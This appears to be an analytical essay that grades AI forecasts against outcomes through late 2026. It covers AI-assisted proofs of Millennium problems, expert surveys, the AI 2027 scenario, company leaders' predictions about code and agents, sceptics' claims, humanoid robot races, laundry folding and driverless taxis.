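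The Navier-Stokes proof surprised OpenAI's own staff. On 1 September the company had set an unreleased model to work on all six remaining Millennium problems, and the researcher Noam Brown said that "we didn't expect it to solve any", The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports. The run began with about 100 copies of the model and grew to as many as 10,000. The copies exchanged 2.7 million messages and found the proof in about 88 hours. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The work on Navier-Stokes alone used millions of dollars' worth of computing.

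Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were already close to a solution, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, with a lot of help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It said that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

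The dispute matters for credit, and it makes the case weaker evidence of what AI can do entirely alone. It matters less for the forecasts, because Buckmaster and Alpöge might well have solved the problem with AI's help soon afterwards even if OpenAI had never tried. On 20 November they announced a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a well-known estimate. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

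Alpöge says he steered the search for this proof from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a 900-page draft proof without AI, which others are still working through. If it holds up, the problem could also be solved without AI in 2026, and people who expected it to stay open for decades had underestimated mathematicians as well as AI.

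### Forecasts about the Millennium problems

In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the 277 experts gave median chances of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and that the other groups gave similar answers. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least a 50% chance by 2030 and a tenth giving 10% or less by 2040. Todd estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

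Some of the cautious panellists started from the historical record of one solution in 25 years. At that constant rate, the chance of another would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. The experts' medians for 2027 and 2030 are almost identical to these figures. Somebody who expected solutions to keep coming at the old pace, and AI to have a part in the next one, would give similar forecasts.

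The prize rules also kept some forecasts low. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding a prize, and it took more than seven in the one case so far. Several panellists concluded that a 2027 award was nearly impossible whatever AI could do. Their forecasts were low partly because of this delay, so the 10% probably understates how likely the experts thought a solution was.

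Questions on Metaculus had similar complications. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) covers who will solve the next problem but not when, and in November 2025 the community gave AI a 38% chance. In June 2026, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median forecast of December 2035. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and only 17 people had answered it.

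Forecasters remained cautious after the Navier–Stokes result. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Prediction markets gave low odds on the Riemann hypothesis, and Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof of it might come in 2050. The low odds for 2026 were easier to defend than Tao's date, because only a few months of the year remained and probably no one outside Anthropic knew how much progress Alpöge had made.

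A few prominent people had made bolder statements. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and a different company produced a solution after 20 months. In June 2025 the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about any of the problems, a claim that proved wrong within 15 months.

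In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", a dismissal that now looks mistaken. Todd counts Schmidt among the few who saw the progress coming, but gives no probability for his forecast, so nobody can compare it properly with the panel's. Schmidt and Hassabis have both led companies that build AI, so, like the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, they may have been right partly because they expected a lot of their own field.

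### Why mathematics moved so fast

The most common explanation is that a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that succeeded more likely. This requires marking that takes little compute and is hard to fool, which is possible for mathematics problems with numerical answers and for proofs in Lean. No program can mark a history essay or a business plan nearly as reliably, so a model has a much weaker signal to learn from in those subjects.

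Some panellists made this argument in 2025. One wrote that mathematics suited language models because text can represent it well and because its answers can be checked, which allows "easy rewards". Companies also had reasons to work on it, since mathematical skill is useful in other research and proving a famous theorem is good publicity.

Mathematics already had checkable answers in 2016, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Reinforcement learning also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because it works by strengthening whatever led to success. No system in 2016 could write out a long argument in ordinary language and occasionally get it right. Once large language models could, reinforcement learning could use the checkable answers to improve them. The researchers in the 2016 survey would have needed to foresee language models to predict this.

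The people who answered in 2025 had seen those models. Many of them expected progress on problems with known answers, but thought that new results would take much longer. They had several reasons:

- An olympiad problem yields to known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can consume a career. One mathematician on the panel wrote that AI could apply known techniques to get new results, but only ones that a top mathematician would find very easy.
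- Training needs problems that someone can mark. One panellist doubted that a method built on such problems could take a model past the best human experts.
- The famous problems seemed to need new concepts. In March 2026 Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had linked before.

Todd expected the same gap, and names it as one of the reasons for that 7%.

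The point about marking was weaker than it looked. Somebody has to know the correct answer to mark a final answer, but Lean can mark a proof without it by checking whether each step follows from the last. It can therefore reliably mark a model's proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before. It isn't clear how much this contributed to the results of 2026. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes found their argument before another model put it into Lean, so Lean confirmed that proof but didn't guide the search for it.

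The argument about new concepts is harder to assess. Tao allowed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could come from either a new connection or a new type of mathematics, and Alpöge's description of two ideas working together sounds more like a new connection. If that is right, known ideas were enough to prove more than most people thought, perhaps because a model has read about far more areas of mathematics than any one person. But mathematicians have only begun to study the proof, and may yet find new concepts in it.

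There was hardly any gap between the benchmark gains and the research results. FrontierMath scores rose from 41% to 94% between the end of 2025 and September 2026, and the Erdős and Navier–Stokes results both came in the same period.

This explanation also limits what we can infer about other subjects from the errors in forecasts about mathematics. Programming has a similar advantage because a computer can run and test the code, but most work does not. Williams says models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

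### What AI had not done by December 2026

Four Millennium problems remained open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, and the "mass gap" problem in the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics. OpenAI's agents had tried to solve all four in September.

AI had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that people can read. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Mathematicians value proofs largely for the ideas in them, which often help with other problems. For now they know that the hypothesis is true without understanding why. After the Navier–Stokes result, some already worried that AI would weaken human understanding of mathematics (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says it has cracked one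 of math's 'Millennium Problems'*, 2026).

People disagree, for a related reason, about whether AI has reached the survey milestone on publishable theorems. The question required a system to come up with the theorems as well as prove them, and to do both routinely and without help. AI has proved enough theorems of the right quality. But people had already posed nearly all of the well-known problems it solved, often decades earlier, and judged them important. Choosing a question that other mathematicians will find worth asking is a large part of research, and no program can grade that choice. A strict judge would say that AI has not yet reached the milestone, and a lenient one would say that it did so in October 2026, 33 years before the date researchers gave in 2016.

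## Predictions by scenario writers, company leaders and sceptics

In surveys and contests, the organisers choose the questions and everyone answers the same ones. People who make forecasts in interviews, essays and posts choose their own questions, and the public mostly remembers the boldest answers. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) logs "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September 2026, its editors had settled five of the 11 predictions, one as a hit and four as misses. This record is a poor guide to how often prominent people are right, because a modest forecast that came true would probably not have been listed.

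The editors credit Eliezer Yudkowsky with the only correct prediction, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. This is misleading, because he had only given it a chance of at least 16%.

Other public claims are too vague to score. A later review of a 2021 essay included "The hype is building", a sentence about 2022, among the predictions it graded. Graders also often have a stake in the result. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of the essay's author, "He got it all right", before listing several errors. Alexander was announcing a new scenario that the two had worked on together.

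### "What 2026 looks like"

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, published the essay *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, 15 months before ChatGPT came out. It is an imaginary history of 2022 to 2026, written one year at a time, with each year building on the ones before. He gave no probabilities and expected real events to diverge quickly from his story. A story with 20 independent details, each 80% likely, has only about a 1% chance of being entirely right, so counting how many details came true is a fairer test.

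| Year | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI companies earn enough to recover training costs within about a year | Right |
| 2024 | Chatbots have already reached most of their likely users | Wrong: ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled |
| 2024 | New factories start to end the chip shortage | Wrong: the shortage got worse |
| 2025 | Developers make models run longer before answering, instead of making them bigger | Right, and slightly late: OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 |
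| 2026 | AI assistants finally work for serious economic tasks | Right |

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 claims about the years 2022 to 2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong, although its total row gives 8 and 6 for the last two categories. Of the 9 claims about 2022, 7 were fully right, compared with 7 of the 16 about 2024.

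The reviewer did the grading in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so another judge might well disagree. One of the claims that most impressed the reviewer was that nobody would train substantially bigger models in 2024. Collier (2026) lists the same claim as a failure in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, because companies did train some bigger models.

Kokotajlo's largest error was to expect that governments and campaigns would use AI propaganda so effectively that by 2026 the internet would have split into territories with different ideologies, with even a separate email client for religious conservatives. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but he is still unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run it do not publish their results.

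He also correctly predicted that language models would become useful agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps, but partly for the wrong reasons. In his story, AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts in 2025, and training on games then turns language models into agents. Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero reached a high human level in 2022, three years earlier than in his story. But the agents of 2025 came from training on coding, mathematics and web research, and games contributed little.

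Kokotajlo thinks he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years", and a correct date reached by the wrong route is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. His forecast of the order of events is more impressive. He expected text-predicting programs to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, and then to work in groups that check one another's output. All of this happened, and few people were describing it in 2021.

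### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional company automates programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It contains many more numbers than the 2021 essay. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, two of the scenario's authors, turned the comparison with reality into a pace ratio:

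pace = observed progress ÷ forecast progress over the same period

A ratio of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast as in the scenario. For example, the authors had expected the best score on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%:

(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19

Progress on this benchmark was therefore about a fifth as fast as forecast. The miss looks dramatic as a ratio because the expected gain was small, so a shortfall of about ten points amounted to most of it.

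The authors have published three overall grades:

| Date | Pace compared with the scenario |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 65% |
| July 2026 | about 75% (preliminary) |
| August 2026 | about 70–90% |

A pace of 75% means that in August 2026, 16 months after publication, the world was roughly where the scenario is after 12 months.

These figures depend heavily on the averaging method. In February, seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. To stop those seven from dominating, the authors averaged the predictions within each category first, which gave 58–66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

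They also had trouble establishing what they had forecast, because the graph they had published contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Readers who remember the graph will think the forecast was much too fast, although the model behind it was almost exactly right.

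The rise since February is also hard to interpret, because the new range partly reflects faster progress and partly a different list of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) dropped the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had missed badly. It also dropped those about computing power in late 2025, most of which had been on pace.

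Their estimate of how much AI speeds up research at AI companies is behind the scenario's schedule because they now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they believed when they wrote it. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would think about AI. The one survey they used to measure this has shown no increase, and they suspect it was a bad choice.

Many of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 held up well. It predicted that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could order food, that few people would use them, and that coding agents would quietly change programmers' work. It was wrong about the competition. It put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the lead is two months at most. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but they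 have seen no sign of that.

The authors graded themselves, and their reputations depend partly on the result, but they published their predictions and verdicts in a spreadsheet. In February they also chose a less flattering average than the one that gave 84%. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate recent forecasts, even though it showed the course of events the authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast. If the August range is right, developments have taken between 11% and 43% longer than the scenario forecast. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys made much larger errors in the opposite direction.

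### Who writes the code

Company leaders make shorter-range forecasts, and the best-known one about programming came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to the transcript in Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he said on 10 March 2025 that the world was three to six months from a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though people would still decide what to build and how to design it.

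He did not say whose code he meant. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of its customers, then qualified this to "many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputes the claim, drawing on public statements and private conversations with employees. It estimates that AI wrote around half of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Including single-use scripts would bring the share closer to 90%.

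Later figures are higher. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that AI wrote 70–90% of the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts merged lines more carefully. For the whole profession, JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey in which more than 15,000 developers estimated the shares themselves.

| Date | Code counted | Written by AI | Months since the forecast |
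|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Merged at Anthropic | about 50% | 7 |
| January 2026 | All of Anthropic | 70–90% | 10 |
| May 2026 | Merged at Anthropic | over 80% | 14 |
| May to July 2026 | Professional developers worldwide | about 47% | 14 to 16 |

Amodei's forecast is most naturally read as covering programmers in general, and on that reading it was much too fast. JetBrains' average of 47% is for code written entirely by agents. Including code that people wrote with some AI help raises the share to about three-quarters, still short of his forecast. This figure comes from scaling the three averages (agents alone, people with AI, people alone) to total 100%, since they add up to 112% because developers chose from ranges.

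For Anthropic alone, his forecast was too early by months rather than years. The figure of over 80% probably understates Claude's share, because the company cannot trace every line and some of the remaining code came from other automated tools. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so he was right to expect a very rapid change.

The share of code AI writes is also a weak measure of how much work it has taken over. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the remaining 20% would still be 1.6 times what the engineer merged in 2024. AI's share can be high mostly because it adds code that nobody would have written before. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

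Redwood Research is more troubled by Amodei's defence of the forecast than by the forecast itself, since he has a commercial interest in making progress look fast. Its reviewer also had a stake, having expected Amodei to be wrong, and claims to have gained an estimated "a little over 1 bit" of credit over him. A forecaster gains one bit over a rival by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the rival gave it. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that the technology had developed roughly as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a ten-year forecast but several times longer than the three to six months he had allowed for reaching 90%.

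### Agents at work and machines smarter than anyone

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. That verdict is harsh, since Altman said only that this "may" happen, and it is more accurate for most companies than for software companies. OpenAI had trouble attracting users to its general-purpose ChatGPT agent, released that July. But coding agents were spreading quickly, and by the middle of 2026 they were writing nearly half of the code in JetBrains' survey.

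Some people in the industry thought such talk had gone too far. Understanding AI, a newsletter, quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in October 2025 that this was "the decade of agents" and that companies' need to raise money encouraged unrealistic promises. His forecast is much harder to prove wrong than Altman's, because a decade of agents could include both slow and fast years.

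Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, was the furthest off. In March 2024 he posted that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". "Smarter" has no agreed test. The forecast was already true when he made it if the word means knowing about more subjects than any one person, but if it means outdoing the best people at every kind of thinking, it was false at the end of 2025 and still false a year later. In mid-2026, Anthropic still saw large gaps between Claude and skilled people in judging which goals to pursue. Musk also missed an earlier deadline, having told the New York Times in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years.

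Todd suggests correcting such forecasts by assuming that whatever AI company leaders promise in six months will take six to 18 months. He says anyone who had done this would have "done pretty well". The table also applies the upper limit, three times the promised wait, to longer forecasts, which goes beyond what Todd proposes.

| Forecast | Promised by | Three times the wait | Position in December 2026 |
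|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | September 2026 | Plausible for Anthropic, very unlikely for the profession |
| Altman: agents change companies' output | December 2025 | about the end of 2027 | Happened in software, unclear elsewhere |
| Musk: AI smarter than any human | December 2025 | June 2029 | Open |

The rule also fits Demis Hassabis's forecast about a Millennium problem, which came true only slightly late. But whether it fits Amodei's forecast depends on whose code one counts, and for longer forecasts the rule allows too much delay to be tested. Musk could be three and a half years late and still satisfy it. The rule is most useful for promises about the next few months, when the leader already has an early version of the product.

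### Hinton and the radiologists

Experts without a product to sell can also predict progress too early. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later earned him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, but added that it might take ten.

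The number of radiologists in the United States instead rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to figures that AI Forecast Ledger cites from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies radiology. Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the present shortage of radiologists. The institute projects further growth of about 26% by 2055 but expects the shortage to continue.

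The number of radiologists is a more direct test of Hinton's advice than of his forecast, which was about whether AI would read scans better than radiologists. He was less wrong about that. By 2020 researchers had built systems that matched or beat radiologists in studies of particular tasks, such as finding breast cancer on mammograms, but no system did better across the whole range of scans and diseases within five years. Radiologists also perform procedures, choose which scans a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

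### Sceptics of language models

Sceptics have usually claimed that a method can never do a particular thing. Such claims can be tested without a date, because a single success refutes them. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an unusually clear claim of this kind in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would therefore never learn this. By 2023 ordinary chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

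LeCun still defends the broader argument. In another interview with Fridman, in 2024, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had from text, and argued that text alone cannot give a machine a proper grasp of the physical world. A model's right answer about a table shows that he had underestimated how much a model can work out about the physical world from text, but it does not settle the broader argument.

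In 2023 he offered a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail. They produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer would be right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer almost never. LeCun predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models of this kind.

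The formula is correct if no error can be repaired, but models have learned to notice their mistakes and backtrack. Since 2024, reasoning models have done better on hard problems by writing more tokens, which is the opposite of what the formula implies. The Navier–Stokes proof came from days of such work. LeCun's five-year prediction runs until early 2028, so he could still be right, but developers would have to replace the method behind most of today's leading chatbots in little more than a year.

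François Chollet, the creator of the ARC benchmark, misjudged AI progress in 2024 and made a correct prediction about it a few months later. ARC consists of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few coloured grids. When he helped to launch a prize for it in June 2024, the organisers announced that progress towards general intelligence had stalled, and the best AI score was about a third. In December OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, or 88% with far more computing power. Chollet immediately conceded that this was a surprising and important advance. He also predicted that o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the benchmark, which people would still find easy. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3% on it, but a year after his prediction newer models had passed 50%.

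Gary Marcus, whose record on images and mathematics is mixed at best, did well with a list of short-range forecasts in March 2024. He expected the year to end with several companies at about the level of GPT-4, a price war, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Nearly all of this happened, and the forecasts were specific enough that he deserves credit for them. His forecast of "no massive advance" was the weakest, because OpenAI announced o3's results in the last two weeks of December. Marcus answers critics of his 2022 article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* by saying that he meant problems such as unreliability, which bigger models had not fixed, and the word "wall" is vague enough to allow that defence.

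Some of Marcus's evidence has been weaker. In a 2025 article for the New York Times, he cited an MIT study in which 95% of companies that tried AI pilots saw little or no return. Understanding AI found that this figure applied to custom-built business tools. Pilots that used general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful implementation 40% of the time. That result supports neither Marcus nor the people who expect AI to transform business at once. It is also hard to reconcile with his advice in the same article to concentrate on narrow, specialised tools.

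In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, who had scored his own forecasts in 2018. They agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000. AI has made great progress on one task, turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, will be much harder to judge.

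## Forecasts about humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles

Most forecasts that predicted too slow a pace of progress were about text, pictures or mathematics. Forecasts about machines that act in the physical world have a more mixed record. The 2016 survey included three robot tasks, and in February 2023 Levermore judged that no robot had managed any of them.

The table shows the survey's waiting times converted into dates. The averaged medians come from Grace and colleagues, and the raw medians and 90% dates come from Levermore.

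| Task | Averaged median | Raw median | 90% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | early 2028 | mid-2026 | 2036 | Reached in April 2026, judging by times |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | early 2022 | late 2021 | mid-2026 | Not clearly shown |
| Assemble any LEGO set from the pieces and instructions | late 2024 | mid-2026 | 2031 | Not shown |

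The researchers' averaged medians placed laundry first, LEGO second and running last. Running came first, and the other two have not happened by their forecast dates, so both the order and the dates were wrong.

### Running

In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half marathon in Beijing and six finished (Mukherjee, 2026, *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*). All six took more than two and a half hours, and most of the robots needed operators to guide them. At the next race, on 19 April 2026, a robot called Flash navigated the course on its own in 50 minutes 26 seconds, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), which was faster than the human world record of 57 minutes 20 seconds.

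The survey asked about 5 km, so the time needs converting:

50 min 26 s = 3,026 s

3,026 s ÷ 21.1 km ≈ 143.4 s per km

143.4 × 5 ≈ 717 s, or 11 min 57 s

The world record for 5 km on the road is 12 minutes 49 seconds. Nobody has held the race that the survey described, but a robot that can keep up this pace for 21 km can presumably do so for 5 km.

A strict judge might object that staff followed the robots in vehicles, swapped their batteries and could step in under four situations. This help would matter less over 5 km, since one team changed its robot's battery only once in the half marathon. The course was a fair substitute for city streets, with slopes of up to 8%, turns of nearly 90 degrees and 100 metres of climbing.

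The race took place just under ten years after the survey, about two years earlier than the averaged median but almost exactly at the raw median, so it is only weak evidence that the researchers were too cautious. The winning time fell by about two-thirds in a year, and after the 2025 race either date might have seemed too early.

Sprinting improved quickly too. The best robot at the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games took more than 12 seconds to run 100 metres. On 26 August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra won the final in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58, according to Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026).

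ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026) reports that a robot that had run 100 metres in 8.86 seconds the day before hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell. Dennis Hong, a professor of mechanical engineering at UCLA, called the speed a significant milestone, but said the fall raised more difficult questions, such as whether robots can stop safely, recognise unexpected obstacles and recover from mistakes.

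Running has some of the advantages that helped AI in mathematics. Results are easy to score by time, and a control program can practise millions of strides in simulation, where a foot hitting hard ground is fairly easy to model. Hardware also improved, and some teams in the half marathon used liquid cooling to lower the temperature of the main joints from 70–80°C to about 60°C.

### Laundry and LEGO

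Robots have folded laundry for years, but slowly. In 2010 a robot at Berkeley took about 25 minutes to fold a towel. In 2025 the start-up Dyna Robotics reported that its robot had folded more than 700 napkins in 24 hours without help, at about 60% of human speed and with a 99.4% success rate.

Clothes are harder to fold than napkins because they vary in shape and arrive crumpled. In November 2025 another start-up, Physical Intelligence, reported that its robot had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. In the company's tests, it succeeded more than 90% of the time on T-shirts and shorts. The tests allowed 500 seconds for more difficult garments and 200 seconds for each T-shirt or pair of shorts, whereas a practised shop worker folds a T-shirt in well under a minute.

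Neither result meets the survey's standard, though a lenient judge could still call laundry folding feasible in the survey's sense. Even then, it would have become feasible about four years later than the median forecasts predicted. On a strict reading, it still isn't feasible, and the date by which the median respondent was 90% sure it would be has passed.

Researchers did not become much more doubtful after the first predicted dates passed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers surveyed in 2023 still gave laundry folding at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

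The LEGO milestone is further off. It requires a robot to build any set, including those with thousands of small parts, using hardware not designed for the purpose. In September 2025 the start-up Generalist showed a pair of robot arms copying small structures that a person had just made from a few bricks. That is impressive for a general-purpose system, but far short of building a large set from printed instructions.

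### Can robots learn to use their hands?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects handling objects to remain difficult for robots for a long time. Brooks co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner and started building humanoid robots at MIT in 1992. He also has a commercial interest in the subject, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots.

Humanoid companies mostly train their robots on video of people working, or on recordings of people operating the robots remotely. In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this would not produce dexterous robots, however much investors spent. His main reason is that video does not record touch, which the human hand senses with about 17,000 light-touch receptors (Fortune, 2025).

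Brooks also thinks that the companies are teaching their robots the wrong thing. A person picking up a glass keeps adjusting their grip to its weight and any slipping. A system trained mainly on images learns where the fingers should go, but not how hard they should press. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, complains that such training reduces robots to "characters in video games". He is less sure of a third argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

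He anticipates the reply that large amounts of data solved similar problems in speech, images and text. He says engineers in those fields had spent decades finding good ways to record and process the signal before they applied machine learning to it, and that nobody has done the same for touch.

The best answer from robot-learning researchers is that people can already do chores by operating robots remotely. In 2024 a team at Stanford published Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two simple grippers and no sense of touch, which human operators used to cook shrimp and do other household chores. If a person can do a chore through such a machine, its cameras and grippers must be good enough for that chore, and the robot lacks the skill to control them. Physical Intelligence's laundry results support this view, because the company's robot improved by practising and learning from its mistakes.

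This is a good reply for chores that two pincers can manage, which probably include folding most clothes. It is weaker for finding a key in a pocket or holding several small objects in one hand, because people rely on touch for these tasks and an operator with two pincers would also struggle. Both sides could therefore be right, since a robot might fold laundry as fast as a shop worker within a few years and still have hands much worse than a person's.

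Brooks's own forecast is hard to score. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", but adds that it may improve markedly in the meantime. He gives no measure for deciding whether dexterity that had improved markedly would still be pathetic.

### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driving were more numerous than those about laundry, and companies spent billions of dollars on the strength of them.

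| Forecast | Made | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: Teslas will drive themselves completely | December 2015 | about the end of 2017 | Tesla began carrying passengers without supervision in 2026, in a few cities |
| Ford: taxis with no steering wheel | August 2016 | 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft's president: most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | September 2016 | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
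| General Motors: large driverless taxi services in big cities | November 2017 | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened to the public in 2022, and GM closed it in 2024 |
| Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |

These examples could be unrepresentative. Brooks has a better sample, 20 predictions by executives and others that he began displaying in 2017, before anyone knew how they would turn out. By his count, none of the 18 due by the end of 2025 has come true, even late.

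His standard is strict. When the executives made their forecasts, a self-driving car usually meant one that needed no human help, and many people expected to own one. Today the phrase mostly means a taxi that works in a mapped area and can get advice from a remote employee. By this looser definition, forecasts of some driverless taxis by about 2020 were roughly right, since Google's sister company Waymo opened such a service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

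Forecasts of large self-driving services in big cities were too early by any definition. General Motors said that it would need two years to launch one. Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, about six and a half years after that forecast.

### The position in late 2026

Waymo provided 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, and by October 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In some of these cities it first admitted only a limited group of riders, and it didn't open to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa until mid-October (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

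*4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that total at least 3,600 cars in Waymo's fleet at the start of September 2026. Brooks cites an estimate that totals about 1,800 for August 2025. The fleet therefore roughly doubled in a year, but was still less than 0.5% of the million robotaxis Musk had promised for 2020.

Waymo may also have been too optimistic. In February 2026, when it served six metropolitan areas, it said that new investment would help it expand to more than 20 additional cities that year, including London and Tokyo. By the end of October it had added about nine US cities, so it would have needed to open more than ten others in two months to meet that plan.

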